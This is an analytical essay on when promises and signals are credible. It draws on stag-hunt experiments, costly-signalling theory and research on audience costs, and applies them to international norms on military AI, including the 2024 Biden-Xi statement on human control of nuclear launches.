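If Artemis promises to hunt stag and thinks Calliope believes her, she does best by keeping the promise, so it is self-committing. But she would make the same promise if she had privately decided to hunt rabbits, because she would then earn 8 if Calliope went after stag and only 7 if Calliope competed for rabbits. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

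Calliope also needs to be fairly sure of Artemis before hunting stag is the better choice. If she thinks Artemis will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag earns her 9p on average and hunting rabbits earns her 7 + p, so stag is better only if p is above 7/8. If she starts at even odds, she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7 to reach that threshold. A promise that both kinds of hunter make has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves her odds unchanged.

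Suppose instead that a hunter who goes for rabbits earns 8 whatever the other does. Someone who has settled on rabbits then gains nothing by lying about it, so a promise to hunt stag is much easier to believe.

### What players did in the laboratory

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, compared these two stag hunts. Their 160 subjects at the University of Manchester played ten rounds, each against a different person. In half the sessions, both players first announced by computer what they intended to choose, knowing from the instructions that they could choose differently. In the game where a defector was indifferent to the other player's choice, both players cooperated in 137 of the 148 cases where both had announced cooperation. In the game with Aumann's structure, they did so in only 32 of 130.

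Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, got nearly the opposite result. He had 252 people in Barcelona, mostly students, play ten rounds with changing partners. One player in each pair marked a slip of paper reading "I intend to play" A or B, and the partner saw it before both chose. They played three versions of Aumann's game, one of which used the payoffs above multiplied by ten. Across these versions, 95% of senders promised to cooperate, and 94% of those kept their word.

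| Game and procedure | Both cooperated without talk | Both cooperated with talk |
|---|---|---|
| Defector indifferent, both announce (Manchester) | 2% | 70% |
| Aumann's structure, both announce (Manchester) | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Aumann's structure, one announces and then chooses (Barcelona) | 16% | 86% |
| Aumann's structure, one chooses and then announces (Barcelona) | 13% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, one announces and then chooses (Barcelona) | not run | 2% |

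The payoffs don't explain the gap between the two cities. When Charness used the Manchester payoffs in Barcelona, with one player announcing, both players cooperated in 101 of 120 pairs. He suggests that two simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret than one, that a handwritten slip may carry more weight than a message on a screen, or that the two groups of students expected different things of each other. I find the last explanation hard to dismiss because expectations in this game are self-fulfilling. Trusting a promise is the better choice when players keep more than 7/8 of their promises. They kept 94% in Barcelona and about half in Manchester, so trusting was sensible only in Barcelona.

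The order of choosing and promising also mattered. In one version the sender had to choose an action before writing the message, so the promise described a decision already made. Of the 85 senders who had chosen to cooperate, 84 promised cooperation, but so did 63 of the 95 who had chosen to defect. A promise therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 and raised the probability that the sender had cooperated from 47% to 57%, well short of 7/8. Cooperation lasted in two of the six groups, collapsed in two and stayed mixed in the other two.

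When senders wrote the message first, the ratio was almost the same, about 1.6, yet 91% of them cooperated, compared with 35% of players who could not communicate. The messages did far more to produce cooperation than to show who had already planned to cooperate.

In the prisoner's dilemma they did neither. Of the senders, 79% promised to cooperate, and about a tenth of those who promised did so. The ratio was almost exactly 1.

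A government that signs a declaration after settling its weapons programme is like the sender who chose an action before writing the message. A government that is still deciding, and will watch how others react, is closer to the sender who wrote the message before choosing.

Other experiments fit this pattern. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared the effects of messages and of seeing a partner's previous move in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a game of chicken. Messages worked better than past behaviour where the payoffs made them credible, and worse elsewhere. Bracht and Feltovich studied a trust game, in which one player invests money and the other decides how much to return. Messages had little effect, but seeing the other player's earlier decision raised cooperation substantially.

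Making a promise solemnly may also make it more believable. In *Coordination with communication under oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues asked players to sign a voluntary oath to tell the truth before a coordination game with cheap talk. Coordination rose by nearly 50 percent, and messages became more truthful. It is much less clear whether a signing ceremony has a similar effect on a ministry, where the person who signs is rarely the person who later decides.

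### Which game does an AI norm resemble?

A stag hunt is an *assurance problem*, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it is confident that the other will. To tell it from a prisoner's dilemma, one can ask whether a party would still gain by breaking the norm if it were certain that everyone else would comply. If so, talk alone achieves little; otherwise, the main obstacle is fear that others won't comply, which talk can reduce.

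Human control of nuclear launches looks more like an assurance problem. A government that was sure its rival kept humans in charge would gain little by automating the decision and would risk an accidental war. Its main reason to automate would be fear that the rival could strike faster than people can react. Testing AI models before release looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, because a company that knew its competitors would spend a month on tests could gain a month on them by skipping its own. Conventional targeting may be similar, since a faster decision helps on the battlefield whatever the enemy does.

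These are judgements about payoffs that outsiders can't see, and the parties to one agreement may be playing different games. A company that fears a disaster with its own model has reason to test it even if no other company tests. Penalties and inspections can also turn one game into the other by making violations less rewarding.

Repetition can also make a promise believable. Farrell and Rabin imagine two competing firms, one of which proposes that both cut output. If each will return to full production once the other cheats, keeping the deal can be profitable. The proposal is then self-committing but not self-signaling, because a firm that plans to cheat also wants its rival to cut output. Antitrust law nonetheless disapproves of such conversations, and Farrell and Rabin think experiments and common sense largely support that disapproval. Talk between rivals who expect to meet again can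 affect what they do even when it doesn't reveal what either intends.

### What an easy agreement can do

The best case for uncontroversial agreements holds even if they don't reveal anyone's intentions. Suppose government A learns from its spies that government B will keep humans in control of its weapons as long as A does. B doesn't know that A has learned this, so B may still expect A to abandon the norm, and may abandon it first. A can foresee that, which gives it a reason to abandon the norm before B does. The norm may then fail even though both governments prefer to keep it and A knows that B does.

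They lack *common knowledge*, in which each knows the other's position, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. The political scientist Michael Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies create common knowledge because everyone present sees that everyone else is watching. Signing a declaration in public creates common knowledge of its text. Afterwards, each government knows that the others have heard of the rule and that they know their rivals have too.

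A text can also supply a *focal point*, an option that people expect each other to choose because it stands out. In Thomas Schelling's example, people who had agreed to meet in New York but forgotten to say where tended to think of Grand Central Station. During the first nuclear arms race, Schelling studied situations that mix conflict and common interest, according to a background paper for the 2005 Nobel Prize he shared with Aumann. The rule "a human decides on every nuclear launch" stands out similarly, because once any exception is allowed, there is no obvious place to stop.

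Near-unanimity makes a signature almost useless as evidence of sincerity, but it helps signatories coordinate, because a rule that 89 parties have endorsed is a more natural place to converge than one that 12 have.

This defence has limits. A text as loose as the New Delhi declaration gives parties nothing to converge on. A ceremony can also create common knowledge that a declaration is empty. If everyone at the summit thinks it is, and can see that everyone else thinks so too, they will coordinate on babbling.

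An easy agreement may also fix attention on a poor option. Farrell and Rabin observe that existing focal points are seldom the best choice. Their diners could both end up at the bad restaurant by the railway station because it is the obvious place. Clark and colleagues saw something similar in a third game, which gave players a positive reason to be truthful about their plans. Players earned 1,000 points each if both cooperated and 900 each if both played safe. Their announcements were mostly honest, but only about half were for cooperation, and many pairs used them to settle on 900. Governments could likewise stay with a weak AI norm if it is good enough that none of them wants to risk proposing a stronger one.

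Finally, a focal point holds only while the payoffs support it. Artemis keeps her promise to hunt stag because she gets 9 from the stag hunt and 8 from deserting Calliope to hunt rabbits. If the price of rabbits rises and deserting gets her 10, the hunters are in a prisoner's dilemma, and Calliope can infer very little about what Artemis will do next from the stag hunts she has turned up for.

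## What kind of cost makes a promise credible?

When deserting earns Artemis 10 and the stag earns her 9, words won't persuade Calliope that Artemis will stay. But Artemis could leave her best bow with a neighbour, who will give it to Calliope if Artemis deserts. If the bow is worth more than 1 to her, she now does better by staying, and she loses nothing if she keeps her promise. Burning the bow in front of Calliope wouldn't make the promise credible, because an honest hunter and a dishonest one would lose the same bow, and neither would have a new reason to stay.

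### The condition a cost has to meet

The economist Michael Spence worked out the general condition in 1973, in the model of education behind Rasmusen's example. For a promise, it becomes:

cost to a sincere party ≤ benefit of being believed ≤ cost to an insincere party

If the left-hand inequality fails, sincere parties don't sign. If the right-hand one fails, insincere parties sign too.

Suppose governments can sign a promise to test military AI systems before using them. Being believed is worth 10 to a signer, signing costs every government 3 in staff time and paperwork, and a signer caught breaking the promise loses 20. A sincere government keeps the promise, so its cost is 3. An insincere one plans to break it, so its expected cost is 3 plus 20 times the chance of being caught.

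- If inspectors detect half of all breaches, it expects to lose 3 + 10 = 13, which is more than 10, and it stays out.
- If they detect 30%, it expects to lose 3 + 6 = 9, and it signs.

The break-even point is 35%. The text, the ceremony and the penalty are the same in both cases, but a signature shows sincerity only in the first. An observer judging a signature should therefore ask who could find out about a breach before asking how solemn the wording is.

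A heavier penalty can make up for weak inspection. With 30% detection, any penalty above about 23 keeps insincere governments out. But if inspectors wrongly accuse one sincere signer in ten, a penalty above 70 keeps sincere governments out as well.

The rule also assumes that being believed is worth the same to both types, but an insincere party can often exploit the trust it gains. If an unkept promise brings it an extra 5, it gains 15 by signing, and detecting 50% of breaches is no longer enough to deter it. Inspectors would have to detect 60%.

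The example gives every signer the full 10, whatever the audience suspects. A buyer who requires a signature and looks no further behaves like that. A more attentive audience would trust signers less once it realised that some were insincere. Suppose that half of all governments are sincere, and that the benefit of signing is 10 multiplied by the probability that a signer is sincere. Insincere governments then sign only until the benefit has fallen to the cost they expect:

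| Chance of detection | Expected cost to an insincere signer | Share of insincere governments that sign | Likelihood ratio of a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 5 or less | all | 1 |
| 20% | 7 | 43% | 2.3 |
| 30% | 9 | 11% | 9 |
| 35% or more | 10 or more | none | no upper limit |

Inspection that catches 5% of breaches is no better than none here, but raising the rate from 20% to 30% makes a signature far more informative. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, find the same sequence for military threats. The outcome changes from full separation to partial bluffing and then to pooling as a state's maximum self-imposed penalty for backing down shrinks.

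### Paying now or paying for a breach

The political scientist James Fearon brought the theory into the study of war in 1997 by distinguishing two ways a state can show resolve. A state *sinks costs* when it spends something at the outset that it can't get back whatever happens. It *ties its hands* when it sets up a penalty that it will suffer later only if it backs down. Time spent negotiating is a sunk cost, and a public vow is the usual example of tied hands.

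A simplified version of the model in Sawada and colleagues' paper shows how the two differ. Suppose a state holds an island that it values at 10 but would never fight for. A rival will certainly take the island if the state looks weak, but will stay away 40% of the time if the state looks resolved. A successful bluff is therefore worth 10 × 0.4 = 4 on average.

A sunk cost of 4 is enough to stop the bluff. A tied-hands penalty must be at least 4 / 0.6, or about 6.7, because the bluffer incurs it only in the 60% of cases where the rival calls the bluff. A resolved state never incurs that penalty, because it fights when challenged, but it bears the sunk cost every time. Tied hands are therefore less of a burden on honest parties, provided that a large enough penalty is available.

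Fearon found that tying hands gives the state a higher payoff on average than sinking costs, but can trap it in a war it would rather have avoided. Similarly, though less seriously, a promise of restraint can trap a government in a rule that no longer makes sense.

Sawada and colleagues propose a less costly method. Before a state knows how resolved it will be in a given crisis, it could adopt a rule that assigns a different visible action to each level of resolve. The actions then need to be distinguishable but not costly, because the state has already given up the choice of which one to take. If the state expects to be resolved most of the time, it should attach the small cost to the rare case in which it is not, so that doing nothing signals resolve.

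A legislature could apply the same idea to an AI norm by requiring the defence ministry to publish a notice whenever it lets a weapon fire without human approval. The notice would cost almost nothing, and its absence would be evidence that no weapon had fired that way. This works only if the ministry can't suppress the notice. Sawada and colleagues suggest laws and automated systems for holding a government to such a rule, but leave the case where the government can tamper with them for later work.

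### Costs that come later or come back

Quek noticed that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ both in whether the sender incurs them at the outset or later and in whether the amount depends on the sender keeping its word. The other two combinations give two more kinds of cost. The examples below come from CSET's 2023 brief.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does keeping the promise change the cost? | AI example |
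|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At the outset | No | Building large facilities for testing AI |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, only a party that breaks it pays | Committing in public to test models |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Running tools that account for the AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the outset | Yes, a party that keeps it recovers some or all of the cost | Investing in AI models that people can interpret |

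*Instalment costs* are fixed costs that fall in the future. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's country, the building is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. Unlike sunk costs, instalment costs can be avoided later if the sender stops paying. A five-year budget for AI inspections is only as believable as the government's intention to fund the fifth year, so the government may need to back it with a tied-hands commitment.

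*Reducible costs* are costs that the sender has already paid but can offset by following through. Someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel is more believable if their bags are packed, because part of the work of leaving is already done. A government that builds bomb shelters makes its threat to fight more credible, because the shelters reduce its losses only if war comes. In the AI example, a developer that pays for interpretable models recovers some of the money if it later inspects them carefully, because inspection is now easier.

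Quek tested all four mechanisms in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z left a disputed territory, and that X's signal carried one of the four kinds of cost. The cost was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6:

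| Mechanism | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Raising the cost from 0 to 10 added 1.84 points to the score for reducible costs, 0.85 for sunk costs and 0.46 for tied hands. The 0.35-point gain for instalment costs could easily be chance (p = 0.147). A cost of 2 raised the score only when it was reducible. In the other three experiments the score fell slightly, though by too little to rule out chance. Fearon conjectured that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender isn't willing to send a bigger one. If so, a government that shows its concern about AI with a token research grant may gain nothing.

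Quek tentatively explains the exception by suggesting that the chance to recover a payment, large or small, gives the sender an understandable reason to follow through. The gap between reducible costs and the others is less certain, because even the score for a threat that cost nothing ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four experiments, depending on the wording. Reducible costs had the lowest score at a cost of zero and matched tied hands at a cost of 10. The finding that a small reducible cost helps is more reliable, because it compares answers to a single wording. All four experiments concerned threats of war between unnamed countries, and a promise of restraint may work differently.

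### Do listeners respond as the models predict?

Government decision makers, not online volunteers, interpret the signals that states send each other. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment on decision makers from Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved these politicians judged a state to be, as they did among the public.

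Three earlier experiments, reported in Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), are less encouraging. People played a game in which some senders were randomly assigned high resolve. In theory, the cost of backing a threat was high enough that all of these senders would sink it and no others would. High-resolve senders were in fact more likely to sink the cost, so doing so was real evidence of resolve. But receivers were no more likely to give way to a threat backed by a sunk cost than to a free one. About half gave way to a free threat, 51% online and 56% in a laboratory at MIT.

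The two studies may not conflict. Respondents to the Knesset survey judged a written scenario, whereas players in Quek's games were paid according to what they did. The sunk cost in the games was also small, and a cost at that level made no difference in the 2017 survey. Listeners may respond only to costs that seem large to them, even when a smaller cost should be enough.

Governments seem to avoid pure sunk costs. Altman and Quek (2024), in *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, reviewed the examples in the mainstream international relations literature and found almost no clear-cut cases. They argue that states prefer to spend the money on something useful, such as a better chance of winning or an advance payment on the costs of war. The same is probably true of spending on AI safety. A laboratory for testing models is useful even to an insincere government, which would also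 like to know what the models can do. The size of a government's safety budget is therefore weak evidence about whether it will act on the test results.

The political scientist Noam Reich offers a rival theory in which resolved states don't use sunk costs or audience costs. In Reich's account, other countries see a state's choice to invest in diplomacy as a sign of hesitation. Looking hesitant hurts a state that is making a threat but may help one that is promising restraint.

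### Who punishes a broken promise?

The credibility of a tied-hands promise depends on the people who would penalize breaking it. For a government, theorists usually assume these are its own citizens. *Audience costs* are the penalties a leader faces at home for making a threat abroad and then backing down.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used experiments embedded in opinion surveys and found that audience costs exist under a wide range of conditions. The costs grew as the crisis escalated, and politically active citizens were especially likely to impose them. Preliminary evidence suggested that people cared about the international reputation of the country or its leader. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz didn't compare the size of these costs with the cost of going to war. That comparison matters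 because a leader will keep a threat only if backing down looks worse than fighting.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They found no case in which a public that opposed a hard line punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. Citizens cared more about whether the policy was good than about whether it matched what the leader had said. Where audience costs did appear, the public had already wanted a tough policy, so it is hard to tell whether people were punishing the inconsistency or the retreat.

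Snyder and Borghard also found that leaders rarely make commitments clear enough to trap themselves. Eisenhower's government, for instance, promised to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". Such wording lets a leader say that the threat never covered a particular case, or that a token gesture fulfilled it.

Defenders of the theory can reasonably reply that if audience costs are heavy, sensible leaders won't bluff, so historians will find few leaders who were punished for bluffing. Snyder and Borghard tried to avoid this problem by examining how leaders made decisions during crises, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found little sign that audience costs influenced them. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, judged that nobody had made a compelling empirical case for or against the theory. Fourteen years later, Sawada and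 colleagues find more evidence that the costs exist than that they are usually large enough to hold a leader to a threat.

The dispute concerns threats, but most of its lessons apply to AI norms. A leader who broke the understanding Bessent described could claim that the operation was not "major". Voters who fear falling behind a rival might approve of the breach. However, Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Makito Takei, which suggests that audience costs can support reassurances as well as threats. Companies answer to customers, staff and investors, who may be stricter or more lenient than voters.

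### Advice to governments and AI companies

In the CSET brief *Decoding Intentions*, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner apply Quek's four mechanisms to military AI, the promotion of AI that respects human rights and privacy, and companies' decisions about releasing language models. They advise governments to fit signals into a coherent strategy, and to practise sending and reading them in tabletop exercises and in talks with allies and rivals. They also warn that a signal can cost more than its sender intended. When the United States promotes "democratic AI", it risks alienating partners who don't share those values, and being accused of hypocrisy if it falls short of them.

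The brief's weakness is that it sorts signals by when and how the sender bears the cost, with much less attention to which senders would find that cost too high. Sunk and instalment costs don't fit its own definition of a costly signal, because the sender bears them whether or not it backs down. A testing facility costs a sincere government and an insincere one about the same. Chip accounting is more promising, mainly because it helps outsiders notice a breach and much less because it is expensive to run. In the earlier example, it could raise detection from 30% to 50%.

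Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* considers a harder problem, in which American companies may build AI so powerful that the United States could threaten the survival of other states. A rival that expects this might start a war to prevent it, so the United States would want to show that it would not use such an advantage.

Suppose that, in their model, each side would lose 10 in a preventive war, dominance would be worth 50 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one, and the rival attacks unless it receives a convincing signal. A restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 60, because it would avoid the war and gain dominance. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive type therefore deters the restrained type too, and the same is true of instalment costs.

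Tied hands work better, but they don't reveal the government's type. If the penalty for breaking the promise is more than 50, an aggressive government signs to avoid the war and then keeps the promise. Both types make the promise, and the rival is safe with either one. For the types to separate, the penalty would have to be at least 60, and the aggressive government would have to think that leaving its advantage unused was at least as bad as an immediate war.

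Penalties that large are hard to find. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if doing so seemed to benefit the United States. Other countries could do little to punish a state that had become more powerful than them.

They argue for trying anyway because a real rival would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States would obtain it, and whether it would misuse it. If the rival would lose 50 by being overpowered and 10 by going to war, it prefers war only when it puts the chance of being overpowered above 20%. Evidence against that outcome with a likelihood ratio of 4/3 would bring a rival at 25% down to the threshold, while a rival at 60% would need a ratio of 6.

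They recommend that the United States combine measures such as appointing officials with a record of restraint, giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action, loosening the secrecy around AI-derived weapons, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI systems should behave. They accept that each measure is probably inadequate alone, but hope that several together may be enough.

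That hope is the weakest part of the argument, because several weak pieces of evidence add up to a strong one only if they don't all fail for the same reason. A government that had decided to exploit its advantage could replace the officials, rewrite the specifications and disregard Congress at about the same time. Patell and Guest acknowledge that some of the measures might also alarm rivals, who could take new rules for AI-derived weapons as a sign that such weapons are coming.

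Their more speculative proposals would take control of the penalty away from the government. In one, *escrow*, the United States would place assets with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise, as Artemis does with her bow. They suggest housing AI chips in another jurisdiction, where American users could still run them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. The deposit could then stay there indefinitely, which avoids the problem of a government waiting to get its deposit back and then attacking.

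An aggressive United States might still try to take the chips back by force, although the host could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack begin. Choosing the size of the deposit is also hard. A sum that would cripple a government today could be trivial to one whose economy AI has transformed. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

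## Does a long negotiation make a simple agreement more credible?

Governments seldom put assets in escrow to back a promise, but they often have to spend time on the text of an agreement, make concessions and perhaps annoy a friendly government. This *negotiation cost* is sunk by the time the parties agree. If a government bears it for a principle that almost nobody opposes, an observer might suspect that the government takes the principle seriously. The sentence on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima in November 2024 is a good test, because the American official who championed it has argued that it was hard to get.

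### From a speech to a sentence

The United States had wanted something like the Lima sentence since at least June 2023. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reports that Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that the White House would seek a global accord under which AI could never authorise the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop. The article adds that a government might be tempted to automate the decision so that its computers could still launch a counterattack if a first strike destroyed the country's leadership.

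In November 2023, Biden and Xi met at Woodside and agreed that their governments would work together on AI safety and risk. In May 2024, a State Department official, Paul Dean, said that the United States would welcome a declaration from China and Russia that humans would control their nuclear weapons, as GZERO Media reported in *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva that month for a long session on AI risks. Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that this meeting, the first of its kind, identified areas of risk for further work but produced no significant results. This may be partly because Beijing sent foreign ministry officials without technical backgrounds to the formal talks, as the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, reports in *AI Dialogue with China*.

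China was slow to commit publicly. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks. In September 2024 China did not endorse a text on military AI from a conference in Seoul that, according to a reporter who later asked Sullivan about it, ruled out AI in nuclear launches. The Biden administration meanwhile put the norm into its own rules with an October 2024 national security memorandum that prohibited using AI to get around existing launch procedures. When the presidents met in Lima on 16 November, the United States was asking China to affirm a rule American officials already had to follow.

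The result was one sentence in the White House readout, the American government's summary of the meeting. It says that both presidents affirmed a need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The sentence doesn't mention AI, although the sentences around it do. An official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Dawn. The agreement consists of matching statements in these two accounts, and neither president signed anything. The readout doesn't define "control" or provide for inspections or a complaints procedure.

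Speaking to reporters that evening, Sullivan called the principle a place to start (White House, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He didn't believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI, but he saw a risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might fail to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything". He also said he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry out the agreement.

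### Sullivan's case for the difficulty

By January 2026 Sullivan was making a stronger claim, that nothing is easy to agree on with the Chinese government, which distrusts American proposals for reducing risk. He concedes that the statement may sound easy to agree on, since hardly any reasonable person wants AI to control nuclear weapons. But Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement with Washington would open "daylight" between Beijing and Moscow. The statement took more than a year to negotiate.

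Sullivan says only that the statement showed the two countries can manage risks together while they compete, which is a claim about whether agreement is possible. To conclude that China intends to keep the norm, a reader must also assume that a government without that intention would have given up during the year of negotiation.

Sullivan told PBS that the negotiation took "nearly a year", about the time between the Woodside and Lima summits, but that doesn't mean officials spent a year working on it. A large government can have a few officials exchange drafts between summits with almost no effort. If the negotiation was a burden for Beijing, most of that burden must have come from concessions or from strain with Moscow.

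Sullivan also took part in the talks and uses Lima to argue for more of them, and a hard-won agreement supports that argument better than an easy one. In the PBS interview he says the two countries agreed, as a matter of policy, to ensure that the decision would never go to an AI, which is firmer than affirming a "need". His account may well be accurate, but outsiders are relying on one side's memory of private talks.

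### What an observer can infer from persistence

Suppose a government loses 4 units of value by spending a year in talks, whether or not it means to keep the promise. The finished statement is worth 6 to a sincere government and 5 to an insincere one, which gains nearly as much in reputation. Both come out ahead, by 2 and 1 respectively, so both stay to the end and an observer can't tell them apart by their patience. If the statement is worth only 3 to the insincere government, it would lose 1 by staying, so it gives up, and staying to the end then shows that a government is sincere.

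The daylight argument can make a long negotiation more likely to screen out insincere governments. Suppose agreeing with Washington annoys Moscow, and this lowers either type's payoff by another 1.5. The total loss is now 5.5, which a sincere government will accept because it values the agreement at 6, while an insincere one won't because it values the agreement at 5. But an insincere government could tell Moscow privately that the words mean nothing. If that reduces its loss from Moscow's annoyance to 0.5, its total loss is 4.5 and it stays in the talks.

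An insincere government may even want the agreement more than a sincere one, because it hopes to benefit from the other side's restraint without restraining itself. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and submitted the same draft as the United States in 1971. After signing, it secretly developed biological weapons on a massive scale, according to the R Street Institute, so its willingness to negotiate was no evidence that it would comply.

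| Cost of talks (sincere / insincere) | Worth of the statement (sincere / insincere) | Who stays to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 / 4 | 6 / 5 | Both |
| 4 / 4 | 6 / 3 | Sincere only |
| 5.5 / 5.5, Moscow annoyed | 6 / 5 | Sincere only |
| 5.5 / 4.5, Moscow privately reassured | 6 / 5 | Both |
| 7 / 7 | 6 / 8 | Insincere only |

In every row, a government that stays in the talks values the statement more than what it gives up to negotiate it. That value can come from a better reputation, a calmer rival or a successful summit, none of which requires the government to keep the promise.

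Even this conclusion holds only if the government knew the cost in advance. Suppose talks cost 1 per quarter, the statement is worth 3, and the negotiators always expect to finish by the end of the current quarter. Continuing always looks sensible, since they expect to gain 3 by spending 1 more. But if the talks last four quarters, the government will have spent 4 on something worth 3. An observer can infer from a negotiation that overran only that the government thought each additional quarter was worthwhile.

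### Why a simple text can take a year

Observers also need to know why the talks were slow, because some causes of delay suggest good intentions and others suggest bad ones.

The parties may have negotiated for a long time because they expected someone to hold them to the text. James Fearon argued in 1998 that states trying to cooperate usually have to bargain over which deal to make and then enforce it. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement is easier, because each can punish the other's cheating later. But a deal that will last also gives them more reason to fight over its terms. Suppose any version of a text is worth at least 4 a year to each side, and each side's preferred version is worth 5. A side loses 4 for every year it holds out. If the text will matter for only two years, the preferred version brings an extra 2, which isn't worth a year's wait. If it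 will matter for twenty, the preferred version brings an extra 20, and a side could rationally hold out for up to five years.

If Fearon is right, hard bargaining suggests that the parties don't regard the text as empty, because nobody would fight over words that everyone will ignore. But it doesn't show that they will comply. An insincere government that expects its rival to cite the text against it also has a strong reason to bargain over the wording, because it will need loopholes.

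The delay may also have come from one side's reluctance about the norm itself, which would be evidence against that side's sincerity. Suppose 100 sincere governments and 100 insincere ones all eventually agree. Among the sincere governments, 80 agree within a month and 20 take a year, because their officials are busy or distrust whoever proposed the text, while 40 of the insincere ones agree within a month and 60 take a year. Agreement alone then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the probability of sincerity at 50%, but agreement after a year has a ratio of 20/60 and lowers it to 25%. If the rates were reversed, perhaps because sincere governments consult their generals before promising anything and insincere ones don't, the same delay would raise the probability to 75%.

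A government may also have no strong view about the norm and withhold its agreement until it gets something else, such as a tariff cut or a visit. Its agreement then shows mainly that it was offered enough in return. Diplomats call this *linkage*, and it is hard for outsiders to detect because neither side likes to publicize it.

Finally, a party may delay on purpose to show that it isn't eager. The economists Anat Admati and Motty Perry modeled this in 1987. Suppose a buyer values a good at either 10 or 6, and the seller doesn't know which. The seller asks 5 now, but would accept 3 from a buyer who had shown by waiting that the good was worth only 6 to them. If waiting reduces everyone's gains by 30%, a buyer who values the good at 10 does better by paying now, gaining 10 − 5 = 5 rather than 0.7 × 7 = 4.9. A buyer who values it at 6 gains only 1 by paying now and 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 by waiting.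 The seller can therefore infer from a delay that the buyer values the good less. Peter Cramton extended the idea in 1992 to bargaining in which neither side knows how much the other values the deal, and found again that those with more to gain tend to settle sooner.

This partly reverses the argument that a long negotiation makes an agreement more credible. A government that keeps negotiating for a year shows that the statement was worth something to it, but if the delay was deliberate, the statement probably wasn't worth much. A government that badly wanted human control over its rival's weapons would have had reason to agree at Woodside.

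### Who gave way in Lima, and on which words?

These explanations predict different things about the negotiating record, and some of that record is visible.

China changed its position on whether to say anything in public. A reporter reminded Sullivan that Beijing had refused the Seoul text and asked what had changed. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," he answered, without explaining the change. If the press described its earlier aim accurately, the United States moved too. In 2023 it wanted a global accord that said what AI must never do, and it got a bilateral sentence affirming a need. Russia was not a party to it. President Putin often boasts of a Russian nuclear-armed torpedo that could cross the Pacific after the country's leaders were dead.

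The wording is easy to accept because to "maintain" human control means continuing current practice, and Sullivan himself saw no imminent danger of that changing. The text also covers only "the decision to use" nuclear weapons. An AI system could analyse the radar data, report an incoming attack, recommend a response and leave a president four minutes to approve it without violating the agreement. A government that wanted faster launches could therefore have accepted the text. If Chinese negotiators had asked to exclude early-warning systems, that would suggest reluctance about the norm itself, whereas mainly trying to keep out any hint of further nuclear talks would suggest worry about where the norm might lead.

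The public evidence fits the second explanation better. GZERO Media describes a general Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks, and that resistance predates any statement about AI. In Lima, Sullivan was careful to distinguish "nuclear risk reduction" from arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. He added that any further steps would be up to China. A government can sincerely want humans to control its missiles and still not want to discuss them with American officials, who may next ask how many it has.

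There is little sign that the two sides traded the sentence for something else. Xi used his opening remarks to attack American export controls on advanced technology, according to WUTC's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Sullivan said afterwards that the controls would stay until the end of Biden's term and that his team would urge its successors to keep them. The White House readout mentions one small exchange of favours, in which the two countries co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the UN. A private trade on another subject would not appear in either government's summary, though.

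The possible harm to China's relations with Russia is the most interesting part of Sullivan's argument and the least documented. He explains why agreement would show a difference between Beijing's position and Moscow's, but doesn't describe any Russian retaliation or complaint. A cancelled visit or a public rebuke would have been good evidence of harm. Beijing could also explain a sentence in a meeting summary to Moscow much more easily than a public vote, such as the 2025 UN vote on AI in nuclear command.

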